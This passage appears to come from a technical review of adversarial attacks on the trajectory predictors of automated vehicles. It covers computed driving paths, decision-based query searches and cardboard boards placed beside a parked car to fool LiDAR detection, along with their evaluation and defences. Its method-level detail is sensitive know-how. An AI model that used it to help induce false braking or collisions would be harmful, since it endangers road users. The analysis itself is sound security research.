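The attack depends more on the victim's speed than on the rest of the traffic. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that computed driving paths assume a certain speed for the victim vehicle. If the victim drives faster or slower than expected, the predictor may still forecast a lane change, but the falsely predicted path may no longer cross the victim's at the critical moment, in which case the planner will not brake.

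Driving the computed path exactly is the least tested requirement of these attacks. Lou and colleagues consider it hard to steer a car precisely along a path computed in advance, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues call this the key challenge for attacks with real vehicles. An attack that shifts the car by only 0.2 metres is harder to notice, but it leaves the driver less room for error, because a deviation of 0.1 metres is half the shift. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect remains if the car strays from its path. They also gave the altered positions directly to the predictors, whereas in a vehicle the detection network adds noise and the tracker smooths out some sudden changes.

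The nearest real-world evidence comes from an attack on object tracking rather than trajectory prediction. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), the attacker moves so that a tracker confuses two objects and swaps their identifiers. Computed paths succeeded in up to 100% of attempts in simulation, while people performing simpler, general-purpose manoeuvres in the real world succeeded in up to 45%. Because the manoeuvres also differed, these figures don't show how much imprecise movement reduces success. They suggest that a person can mislead this kind of software by movement alone, but much less reliably than a simulation would indicate.

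Changing a car's history can also make its original manoeuvre impossible, as Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*. A driver who means to turn left might shift so far that the turn is no longer possible, and the forecast that the car won't turn would then be correct. The check on the three positions after the altered stretch guards against this only for a second or so.

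### Does the attacker put himself in danger?

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, doubt that anyone would want to carry out the driving attack, because it may endanger the attacker. They say this in one sentence of their introduction and give no evidence for it. Whether the danger would deter an attacker depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

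The attacker is most at risk in the hidden lane change. The attacker pulls in front of a vehicle that does not expect it, so if the victim hits anything, it will probably hit the attacker's car. The attacker runs the same risk in an attack that Schumann and colleagues devised, in which the attacker's own path ends in a collision with the victim.

The objection is weak for the fake lane change. The attacker's car continues straight in its lane while the victim brakes beside it and drops back, so the danger is mainly to the victim and the vehicles following it. A pile-up could still spread to the next lane, but the attacker is already moving away. In the fake braking manoeuvre, the attacker is 10 metres in front of a vehicle that slows down, which is again safer for the attacker than for the traffic behind.

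Lou and colleagues list three motives for attacks on prediction: injuring a particular person, damaging the reputation of a competitor's vehicles and causing traffic jams. Needless braking would serve the last two, so an attacker with those aims could choose the variants that are safest for him. Someone who wants to injure a person may accept some risk, as insurance fraudsters do when they stage collisions while in the car. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest having software steer the attacker's car for precision, in which case he might not need to be in it.

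Danger would make the attack less attractive but no less feasible. Zheng and colleagues propose an alternative in which the attacker stays away from the road but must be able to alter the map on the server from which the victim vehicle downloads it. The attacker still needs the predictor's parameters or access to its interface.

In practice, the driving attack may not be worth the effort, because any driver can make an automated vehicle brake by cutting in front of it, with no knowledge of its software. The computed path adds deniability, since the attacker's car stays in its lane and appears to drive normally. But this deniability is limited, because the victim vehicle's cameras may record the attacker's number plate, and its tracker may record the path the attacker drove.

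## Driving attacks with realistic motion and less knowledge of the model

The 2022 driving attack left open whether a car can drive the computed paths. It also required either knowledge of the victim's predictor or up to about a thousand queries to it. Later studies mostly addressed one of these weaknesses at a time. The studies most careful about realistic motion usually gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, while the main attempt to use less information left vehicle motion out of its search.

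### Steering and accelerating instead of shifting points

The first attack shifts recorded positions, and a small shift can imply violent motion. Given three successive positions $x_{k-1}$, $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$, recorded $\Delta t$ apart, the estimated acceleration is

$$a_k = \frac{x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Shifting only the middle position by 0.1 metres changes this estimate by $0.2/\Delta t^2$. The change is a gentle 0.8 m/s² at two positions per second, but 20 m/s² at ten, which is about twice what an ordinary car can manage in an emergency stop. Sparse recordings can make a path look smoother than it is, because they leave out the car's motion between recorded positions.

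Cao and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, soon after the first attack appeared. They also criticised the use of dataset statistics to limit motion, because the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². This criticism is only partly fair to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who set their limit at three standard deviations from the average, which was 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes.

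AdvDO, the method that Cao and colleagues proposed, changes what the driver does instead of where the car was. It describes driving by two control inputs: the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the turning radius and depends on the steering angle. A simple vehicle model, the kinematic bicycle model, turns these inputs into motion. Over a time step of length $\Delta t$, the speed $v$ changes by $a\,\Delta t$ and the heading $\theta$ turns by $\kappa v\,\Delta t$. The position $p$ moves a distance of $v\,\Delta t$ in the direction of the heading, with speed and heading taken from the start of the step:

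$$p_{\text{new}} = p + v\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

The program first fills in the gaps in the recording by finding control inputs that take the model car through the recorded positions in much shorter time steps. This gives usable estimates of speed and steering. It then alters these inputs over 30 rounds of projected gradient descent. In each round, it computes the new path with the vehicle model, runs the predictor on that path, and works backwards through both to find how each input should change. The objective rewards forecast error and penalises coming close to other cars, straying more than about 1 metre from the original path, and exceeding the limits of a real vehicle.

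Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, against the predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. In AgentFormer, one car's state at one moment can directly affect another car's state at a later moment. The team also re-ran the first attack, once with its own limits and once with limits taken from real vehicles. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Predictor | No attack | First attack, own limits | First attack, vehicle limits | AdvDO, present state fixed | AdvDO, present state free |
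|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The first attack produced paths that curved too sharply in 9% to 14% of cases under its own limits, and it had almost no effect under vehicle limits. This is probably because its scaling step shrinks the whole perturbation as soon as one part breaks a limit. AdvDO shows that drivable paths with a large effect exist, so the first attack's search failed to find them.

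The two AdvDO columns differ in what the attacker may change. In the weaker version, the car must have its original position, speed and heading at the moment of the forecast, and ADE rises by 15% to 32%. In the stronger version, only the start of the history is fixed, and ADE rises by 70% to 85%. The larger figures may overstate the attack's effect. AdvDO compares the forecast with the recorded path, but a car that has arrived in a different place at a different speed might no longer follow that path, so some of the measured error could come from correctly forecasting the changed driving.

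Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the altered paths drawn on a map and judged that, on average, 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. The test was small, and it doesn't show how the driving would look to someone in the next lane.

Cao and colleagues also connected the predictors to two planners. One keeps to the middle of the lane, and the other can choose from a wider range of paths. When the victim vehicle replanned every half second, the attack led to 12 collisions in 150 scenes with the first planner and 7 with the second, which also left the road in 23 scenes. When the vehicle followed a single six-second plan, these counts rose to 26 and 10 collisions and 43 departures from the road, so frequent replanning offsets some of the attack's effect. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind the victim could not brake when the victim stopped. One of the collisions illustrated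 in the paper happened this way. The paper gives no collision counts for the same planners without an attack. The simulation suggests that the attack could cause collisions, but it can't show how likely they are.

### What the car does after the forecast

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) took up the question of whether the forecast is wrong or the driving has changed. Their method alters the control inputs both before and after the forecast, so that the attacker's car has to remain able to complete its original manoeuvre. Acceleration may change by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The path must also stay within 0.9 metres of the original. The program enforces this distance with the penalty

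$$-\ln(0.9 - d),$$

where $d$ is the deviation in metres. The penalty grows without bound as $d$ approaches 0.9. For the part of the path after the forecast, $d$ is the distance to the nearest point of the original route, which allows the car to run early or late but not to take a different route.

The experiment used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. Trajectron++ received 1.2 seconds of history, at ten positions per second, and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The team chose moments when the automated vehicle could only just stop before the junction. The results below are for attacks that maximise ADE.

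| What the attack changes | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Largest shift of a past position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.5 | none |
| Past positions | 4.05 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| Past positions, with the first attack's limits | 3.07 | 49.4 | 0.71 |
| Past control inputs | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Past and future control inputs | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

An average acceleration of 50 m/s² is five times that of gravity, so the large errors in the second and third rows come from paths that no car could drive. Requiring drivable motion removes most of the effect, and requiring a consistent manoeuvre afterwards removes most of the rest. More of the effect remained when the attack maximised the error at the last step instead of the average error. Even with both requirements, ADE was then 0.58 metres, five times the normal error.

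These figures probably make the first attack look worse than it is. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the limits derived from the simulator data were very loose because the data includes several collisions with extreme accelerations. The short time step also turns small shifts into very large accelerations. However, a forecast of 1.2 seconds leaves little time for an error to grow, and the same attack might have a larger effect on a forecast of six seconds.

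*SA-Attack* reported a result more favourable to the attacker in 2024. Its program first searches for the path that most disturbs the predictor, whether or not a car could drive it. A path-following algorithm then steers a model car towards that path and back to the position the real car reached next. No altered path required an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², yet ADE rose by 120% on average. The forecasts covered three or six seconds, which may account for much of the difference from the simulator study. Returning to the car's real next position also constrains later driving less than the whole-path limit of Schumann and colleagues.

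*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) presents another attack, which describes the car's motion along and across its lane. It reports success rates above 87% on two predictors and two datasets, and hard braking in a production-grade simulator. It also reports that the attack tolerates noise from the software that feeds the predictor, which the first study left out by giving the predictor exact positions.

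Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a coming collision. In more than 70% of cases, the altered path ended in a collision with the automated vehicle while the predictor still forecast a harmless turn. In the drivable versions of this attack, however, the past positions moved by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average, and the forecast stayed close to the original one. The altered past positions barely misled the predictor, and the attacker's car then departed from the forecast over the next 1.2 seconds. A driver who knew nothing about the predictor might have had much the same result by swerving suddenly. The team doesn't report that comparison, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the limits of forecasting than of the value of knowing the model.

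### Changing the forecast for a third car

In all these attacks, the attacker makes the forecast for his own car wrong. But a predictor computes each forecast from the histories of everyone in view, because drivers react to one another. A driver who is about to be cut off, for example, will probably brake. The attacker's movements are therefore also an input to the forecasts for other cars.

Cao and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. In their example, the attacker's path changes the victim vehicle's forecast for a neighbouring car from a right turn to a left turn, even though that car drives normally and the victim records its positions correctly. This is the closest an outsider can come to faking another road user's behaviour just by driving. An intruder with write access could fake it more directly by overwriting the other car's positions.

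The attack had a small average effect on the forecasts for road users other than the attacker. Cao and colleagues report an ADE for these forecasts of 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 with Trajectron++. They describe this measure as the change in the forecasts, but the values are so close to the ordinary errors of 1.83 and 1.88 metres that they are more likely to be the errors under attack. If so, the attack adds 0.1 to 0.2 metres of error, compared with well over a metre in the main results. The team concludes that the forecast for the attacker's own car is the easier target. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang, Hu and colleagues that deleting the other road users from a scene made little difference to the driving attack.

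An average over a whole scene includes distant cars that the attacker can hardly influence, so the effect on a car right beside him could be much larger, as it was in the example. The study doesn't report how often an attacker can make the model forecast a chosen manoeuvre for a chosen third car, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

### A search that needs only yes or no

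All the attacks so far in this section need the predictor's parameters, which *SA-Attack* lists as a limitation on its real-world use. The first study's particle swarm search did not need them, but it needed the coordinates of every forecast.

*DTP-Attack* (2026) reduces each answer to a yes or no. For a fake lane change, the answer is yes if the forecast deviates sideways by more than 2 metres on average. For fake braking or acceleration, the threshold is 3 metres lengthwise. A no doesn't show how close the attempt came, so the attack program can't simply move in the direction that increases the error.

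It starts from the other end, with a path that already works. The program draws random paths near the original until one produces a yes. This path is usually crude and far from normal driving. The program moves it towards the original for as long as the answer remains yes, which brings it close to the boundary between paths that work and paths that don't. From there, it alternates between two kinds of step:

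- A sideways step moves the path at right angles to the line that joins it to the original. The distance to the original hardly changes, but the program reaches a new stretch of the boundary.
- An inward step moves the path closer to the original. If the answer turns to no, the program discards the step and tries one that is 10% shorter.

The search ends when the inward steps become negligible. The right angles are in the space of all the path's coordinates, which has twelve dimensions for the six positions in an ApolloScape history. In one ApolloScape scene, the deviation from the original path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and to 0.29 metres after 2,007. In the main comparison, the team allowed 1,000 queries per scene.

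The team tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes from each of two datasets, nuScenes and ApolloScape. It counted an attempt to fake a manoeuvre as successful only if the path also passed a check on vehicle motion. Success rates were 76% to 81% for predictors without a map and 41% for Trajectron++ with one, so a map evidently helps but does not prevent the attack. In a separate test of attacks on general accuracy, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value, for example from 1.00 to 4.23 metres for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape.

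The size of these errors depends on a threshold the attacker chooses, so it is weaker evidence about the predictors than it may seem. The search is designed to finish close to that threshold, and a higher one would usually have given larger errors and larger shifts. The limit of 0.45 metres on the shifts is an average over the path, so individual positions may have moved further. It comes from published values of 0.12 to 0.45 metres, which are for the test of general accuracy, not the faked manoeuvres.

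*DTP-Attack* did better than particle swarm optimisation in the team's comparison, but the team had limited the older method to the range of shifts that *DTP-Attack* had found.

### Where the answers would come from

A predictor returns coordinates, and in the experiment the team's program turned them into a yes-or-no answer by comparing them with the path the car later took. Someone therefore still has to read the forecast and know the later path before the attacker gets that answer. The method reduces how much each query reveals, but it still depends on query access.

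An outsider on the road sees only how the victim vehicle moves. A yes-or-no method could in principle work from outside by treating the vehicle's braking as the answer. *DTP-Attack* doesn't test this idea, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The search relies on every answer being right, but a vehicle brakes for many reasons, and a planner may ignore a large forecast error or react to a fairly small one, as in the first study's Apollo example.

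Repeating the queries on a road is a bigger obstacle. Each query on ApolloScape needs three seconds of history, so a thousand queries would take 50 minutes of driving even if the attacker lost no time between them. He would also have to return the victim vehicle and the surrounding traffic to the same starting point each time, instead of replaying a recorded scene on a computer. The crude paths at the start of the search would also be conspicuous.

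An attacker who had a vehicle with the same software could repeat the scene on private ground. But he might then be able to read that vehicle's forecasts directly, without guesswork about braking. Either way, the second vehicle is useful only while both run the same version of the predictor.

### Computing the path on another model

With a surrogate model, an attacker can prepare an attack without outputs from the victim's model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines a strict version in which the attacker has complete access to the surrogate but no access to the victim model's parameters, and sends that model no queries while preparing the attack. If a path prepared this way also misleads the victim's predictor, the attacker needs no internal access to the victim.

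Cao and colleagues measured how much of AdvDO's effect carries over from one predictor to another by dividing the extra error on the second by the extra error on the first. This is a better measure than the first study's, which also counted the errors that the second predictor makes without an attack. At least 77% of the effect carried over between predictors of the same design, such as AgentFormer with and without a map. The paths also had an effect across the two designs, but the 77% figure doesn't apply there. The results across designs are the relevant ones for an outsider, who would seldom know the design of a carmaker's predictor.

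Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *EL-Attack*, instead trained a network to generate misleading paths. They trained it against the predictor VectorNet, then applied it to two others, TNT and Traj-LLM, which builds on a large language model. They report success rates of 89.2% on VectorNet, 87.6% on TNT and 41.6% on Traj-LLM. Their description suggests that they did not retrain the generator for TNT or Traj-LLM, in which case those attacks required no queries. However, the generator takes as input the future paths of both the attacker's car and the victim vehicle, which an attacker on the road could only estimate.

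Bai and colleagues' comparison with older attacks is doubtful. They tested VectorNet and TNT on Argoverse, but three pairs of their error figures for the older attacks match, to the second decimal, figures that Cao and colleagues had published for AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it weakens confidence in the rest of the table.

Other research suggests that attacks transfer more readily between models. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, a platform for comparing predictors, found that attacks computed on different models were similarly successful, and inferred that an attacker may not need access to the victim's model. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) calls such attacks "remarkably transferable", provided that the models were trained on similar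 datasets.

*STEP* deliberately trains and tests all its models under the same conditions, which makes comparisons fair and probably also makes transfer easier. Cao and colleagues used one public dataset throughout, and so did Bai and colleagues. A carmaker is likely to train its predictor on its own recordings, with histories from its own tracker. Even with the same training data, attacks in the first study transferred weakly to Trajectron++. Using a surrogate is the most credible way for an outsider to attack, but the published figures come from conditions that favour the attacker.

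### "Black-box" and "no internal access"

Researchers use "black-box" both for attacks that query the victim's predictor and for attacks that never interact with it. Internal access includes query access, so only the second kind of attack requires no internal access.

| Experiment | What the attacker used to compute the path | Black-box? | No internal access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, main results | Parameters of the attacked predictor | No | No |
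| Cao and colleagues, transfer | Parameters of another predictor | Yes | Yes |
| *SA-Attack* | Parameters of the attacked predictor | No | No |
| Schumann and colleagues, simulator study | Parameters of the attacked predictor | No | No |
| *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead*, transfer | Another predictor | Yes | Yes |
| *DTP-Attack* | Yes-or-no answers computed from the attacked predictor's forecasts | Yes | No |
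| Bai and colleagues, TNT and Traj-LLM | A generator trained against VectorNet | Yes | Apparently |

The last column covers only the victim's predictor and its data. An attacker without internal access would still have to measure the positions of the surrounding traffic with his own sensors and estimate where it would move next. In the experiments on recorded traffic, the attacker was given exact positions and future movements, though the first study suggests that having to estimate the movements weakens the attack only slightly.

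There is still little evidence from real cars. *SA-Attack* and *DTP-Attack* altered recorded paths on a computer, Cao and colleagues added simulated planners, and the people in the simulator study drove normally, and the attack was computed afterwards. Bai and colleagues come closest to a road test. They describe trials on a "virtual-real testing platform" and list the effect on real automated vehicles among their research questions. Such platforms often place a real vehicle among simulated traffic. If theirs does, the victim's reaction is real, but nobody has to steer the attacker's car along the computed path.

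## Objects placed around a parked car

A driving attack requires someone to steer a car along the computed path, which nobody has yet shown on a road. Lou and colleagues instead left the attacker's car parked and put ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around it. As the victim vehicle approaches in the next lane, its laser scanner picks up the objects together with the car, and the detection network reports the car in a slightly wrong place or at a wrong angle. The tracker turns the changing errors into apparent motion, and the predictor forecasts that the car will pull out. The planner then brakes, speeds up or changes lane to avoid a collision.

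Lou and colleagues presented this method in 2024 as the first physical-world attack on trajectory prediction, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe it the same way in their survey. The error begins in the detection network, so the state history is false, unlike in a driving attack.

### How a stationary car appears to move

A LiDAR detection network estimates a car's bounding box from the shape of the cluster of laser points the car reflects. A board next to the car adds points to the cluster, which may cause the network to shift or rotate the box. Earlier attacks with objects mostly tried to hide a car or to create one that wasn't there. Lou and colleagues measured how the box changes when the car remains visible. They tried 500 object positions in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and found that the box mostly moved by less than 1 metre in each direction. The heading errors fell into separate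 groups, and in one of them the network confused the car's front with its back.

The error in the parked car's detected position changes as the victim vehicle approaches, because each frame captures the car and the objects from a new angle. The predictor treats this change as motion, whereas a constant error would do little harm. At two positions per second, a bounding box that jumps 0.5 metres towards the road would lead the constant-velocity model to place the parked car 3.5 metres from its true position after three seconds, which is almost a lane width.

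Most such errors are harmless. In a preliminary trial, boards in random positions caused a false forecast that pointed away from the test car's path. The team then searched for positions by brute force and found some for which the false forecast crossed the path and the planner braked. When the test car approached faster, the same boards no longer posed a threat. An attacker therefore needs a false forecast that crosses the victim's path whatever the victim's speed.

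Since ADE ignores direction, the team instead measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the victim's planned path. The smaller this distance, the more likely the planner is to react.

### Why the latest state matters most

Lou and colleagues tested Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, giving each model a history of five states. They used projected gradient descent to perturb one state at a time and added random noise to the other four. The table gives their published figures for the average distance, in metres, to the victim's planned path.

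| Perturbed state | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Four steps before the latest | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Three steps before | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Two steps before | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| One step before | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Latest | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Lou and colleagues give a different reason for each predictor's sensitivity to the latest state. Trajectron++ reads the history with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next and relies heavily on the newest entry. AgentFormer converts the whole history to coordinates centred on the latest state, so an error in that state affects the rest of the history. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) also analyses which inputs predictors are most sensitive to.

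For Trajectron++, an error in the second-latest state is nearly as effective as one in the latest. The same is true of the constant-velocity model, where moving the second-latest position away from the road works almost as well as moving the latest one towards it. An error in any of the three oldest states changed the distance for Trajectron++ by at most 0.4 metres in this test, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues had described the model as using the whole history.

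These figures come from changing numbers in the predictor's input, without placing objects or running a detection network. They show what an attacker could gain by producing exactly the right error, which is harder with cardboard objects than by editing the input.

### Working backwards from the forecast

Projected gradient descent can't optimize the objects' positions directly against the forecast, because some of the processing between the laser points and the predictor has no usable gradient. Trying positions one by one is slow. Lou and colleagues therefore start at the predictor and work back towards the objects.

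The first stage looks for an error $\delta$ in the latest state, made up of two shifts in position and one in heading. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\lVert \hat{Y}_v(\delta) - P_v \rVert_2 + \min_{b \in B} \lVert \delta - b \rVert_1\Big].$$

Here $\hat{Y}_v(\delta)$ is the false forecast for the parked car, $P_v$ is the victim's planned path at speed $v$, and $B$ is a set of errors that objects caused in trial placements. The first term pulls the forecast towards the victim's path, and the second keeps the error close to one that objects can produce. The program keeps only errors for which the forecast path and the victim's path collide.

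In the second stage, the program matches each of these errors to the trial placement that caused the most similar error. It then tries small variations of that placement and keeps the best one.

$\mathbb{E}_v$ is an average over speeds, which the attacker needs because he doesn't know how fast the victim will be going. He chooses a fixed point on the road, the attack point, and plans for the moment when the victim reaches it. From there, the scanner has the same view of the car and the objects at any speed, so the error in the latest state should also be the same. The older states do depend on speed, since a faster vehicle was further away half a second earlier. The program therefore simulates the approach at several speeds and looks for an error that works across all of them, which is feasible because the older states matter so little.

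The effect fades after the victim passes the attack point, because the false state is then one of the older states. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle braking suddenly at the attack point may resume normal driving a few frames later.

### What the "collision rate" counts

For the main test, the team selected 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording car approaches a parked car. The victim's software consisted of the PIXOR detector, the CenterPoint tracker, the Trajectron++ predictor and a model predictive control planner, which repeatedly computes the best short-term path. The team used the original recording to plan each attack, then selected frames to simulate an approach at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times the recorded speed.

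The attack achieved a collision rate of up to 63%. To calculate this rate, the program moves the outline of the parked car along its false forecast and the outline of the victim vehicle along its planned path, and counts a collision if the outlines overlap in any future frame. No vehicle hits anything in this test, even in simulation. The rate is the share of forecasts that produce an overlap, so it measures how often the planner has a false reason to react.

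The 63% collision rate required 2,000 queries to the victim's software per attack. With that many queries, the average distance to the victim's path was 4.7 metres, and the planned path changed by 2.2 metres on average. With only 100 queries, the collision rate was 40%. Brute force was much less efficient, since its collision rate with 2,000 queries was lower than the two-stage method's with 400.

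The team also classified the planner's reactions in 400 cases, with 100 queries per attack, and rated more than half as hazardous. A plan counted as sudden braking or acceleration if it differed lengthwise by more than 2 metres from the plan without an attack, and as a lane change if it differed sideways by more than 1 metre. The first threshold is low, because a vehicle can fall 2 metres behind over a three-second plan by slowing at less than 0.5 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The classification therefore doesn't show how many of the 400 reactions, if any, were violent.

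The objects in this test were small clusters of laser points that the team added to the recordings. The program could put them in mid-air above the car, where a real object would need support. The trials with the test car provide more useful evidence about real objects.

### Sixty-five runs with a test car

The test car carried a 32-beam LiDAR and a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres, and ran the same models as in the dataset test. The parked car was a Tesla Model 3 with two boards on tripods beside it. The team planned the attack from a recording made at 5 km/h, then drove past at 5 or 10 km/h. They counted a run as a success if the planned path changed by more than 1 metre on average.

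| Condition | Parked car on the | Speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed positions | left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Computed positions | left | 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Computed positions | right | 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Computed positions | right | 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Random positions | left | not stated | 0 of 5 |
| Random positions | right | not stated | 0 of 5 |
| Brute-force positions | left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
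| Brute-force positions | left | 10 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Boards 0.1 m out of place | left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Boards 0.3 m out of place | left | 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |
| Boards rotated | left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further left | left | 5 km/h | 2 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further right | left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |

The computed positions succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the random ones in none of 10, so the choice of position clearly matters. The advantage over brute force is less certain. With the parked car on the left, the computed positions succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and those found by brute force in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

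Lou and colleagues call the attack "velocity-insensitive", and the success rates at the two speeds support this. However, the average distance to the victim's path fell less at 10 km/h than at 5 km/h. On the left, it fell from 4.78 metres to 3.50 at 5 km/h and 4.12 at 10 km/h. On the right, it fell from 4.71 metres to 3.14 and 3.62, respectively. Averaging over speeds evidently reduces the dependence on speed without removing it, and 10 km/h is still slower than most city traffic.

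The team recorded the laser points and positions during each run and fed them to the driving software afterwards. The boards, reflections and detection errors were therefore real, but the software only planned the braking, and the test car did not carry it out. The danger at these speeds would be small, since a car travelling at 5 km/h can stop within three seconds by slowing at only 0.5 m/s². A sudden stop at 50 km/h with traffic behind would be far more serious, but nobody has tested the attack under those conditions.

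All the runs used one test car, one scanner and one parked car. The detector, PIXOR, dates from 2018, and newer networks might place the bounding box more reliably. The software also had no camera input. A camera could show that the parked car is standing still even when the scanner data suggest that it is moving. Lou and colleagues expect that objects with suitable shapes and textures could mislead both sensors at once, but they didn't test this.

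### Defences that the team tried

Lou and colleagues proposed a check on the parked car's heading, because under attack it sometimes reverses from one frame to the next. The check uses the kinematic bicycle model to calculate the largest turn that a real car could make between two frames:

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta t$ the time between frames, $\theta_{\max}$ the largest steering angle and $L_w$ the distance between the axles. If the heading changes by more than this in at least two frames, the software replaces the suspicious states with ones that it calculates from earlier motion.

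The team compared this check with three existing defences on 400 attacks, each planned with 100 queries.

| Defence | Collision rate | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| Heading check | 25% | Flagged 178 of 400 attacks |
| Adversarial training (further training on attacked histories) | 35% | FDE on ordinary scenes rose from 2.18 to 2.22 m |
| MC-dropout (random variation in the detection network) | 18% | Five runs of the network instead of one |
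| PercepGuard (a check on how boxes move over time) | not reported | Flagged 4 of 400 attacks |

None of these defences stops the attack. The heading check takes little computation, but a box that shifts without turning passes it. The check may also raise false alarms on parked cars. Their speed is close to zero, so the formula allows almost no turn, and ordinary noise in the detected heading could exceed the limit. Lou and colleagues don't report how often the check flags scenes without an attack. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the check and avoids causing heading errors.

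### A second team runs the attack again

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) came closest to replicating the attack in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*. They reran it on 50 nuScenes scenes with the same four kinds of software and measured a collision rate of 42%, compared with 27% for brute force. The rate is lower than the original 63%, but the scenes were different and the attack had 1,000 queries instead of 2,000. The rerun is not fully independent, because one of its six authors works at the City University of Hong Kong, where the original study's first and last authors also worked.

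Yu and colleagues wanted an attack that lasts longer than one moment. Their program calculates a separate error for each of five successive forecasts, then uses particle swarm optimisation, as the first driving attack did for its paths, to find object positions that reproduce the whole sequence. The collision rate rose to 64%. Over the last four forecasts up to the attack point, it averaged 53%, compared with 26% for the original method.

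The re-run also suggests that the original attack depends on the victim passing almost exactly through the attack point. In the supplement by Yu and colleagues, the original attack's collision rate fell from 42% to 12% when the victim was 1 metre from that point, while the new method still reached 62%. In the trials with the test car, 5 of 10 runs with a 1-metre sideways offset succeeded, which is a smaller drop, though by a different measure.

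Yu and colleagues report odd distances for the same test. With the original attack, the average distance to the victim's path grew to 15.3 metres at an offset of 1 metre, compared with 8.9 metres without any attack. If the attack had simply stopped working, the distance should have been near 8.9 metres. The misplaced attack may have sent the forecast away from the victim, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

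Yu and colleagues tested their method only on recordings, again with simulated objects above the car, so the 2024 trials remain the only ones with real objects.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a lidar recording of the scene, the path that the victim vehicle would normally plan, and a copy of the vehicle's detection network, tracker and predictor. He needs no write access and never touches the vehicle. Lou and colleagues also assume that he can't see its live sensor data.

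The attacker can make the recording himself by driving a LiDAR-equipped car past the parked car. In the trials, however, the same car made the recording and served as the victim, so the attacker's scanner was identical to the victim's and sat at the same height. A different scanner would pick up different points from the same boards, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain.

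The software is harder to obtain. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick the carmaker's system designers into revealing it or reverse-engineer a vehicle identical to the victim, and that open-source driving software would make this easier. They cite no case of anyone obtaining a carmaker's models in either way, and they didn't try to, since their victim ran published models that they had trained themselves. Deceiving a designer is also a kind of break-in, at the company rather than the vehicle. Reverse engineering would have to recover three working models from one vehicle. Even with open-source software, an operator may have retrained the networks on its own data, in which case the public parameters wouldn't match those in the vehicle. A well-funded attacker might plausibly try these methods, but the experiments don't support the claim that they would provide the software.

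The first stage of the attack computes gradients through the predictor, so it requires the predictor's parameters. The detection network and the tracker only have to run on the attacker's computer and return their results. Brute force needs only query access to the whole chain, and it still succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. A working copy of the software might therefore be enough, even if the attacker can't read the parameters of its networks.

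Both teams tested their attacks when the attacker's predictor differed from the victim's. Lou and colleagues computed positions with Trajectron++ and used them against AgentFormer, where the collision rate reached at most 31%. In the same test by Yu and colleagues, the collision rate was 28% for the original attack and 26% for their own. The newer attack thus lost its advantage in collision rate when the predictor was unknown, although it still changed the victim's planned path slightly more. The detector and tracker appear to have stayed the same in these tests, so attacking a carmaker's unknown software would be harder.

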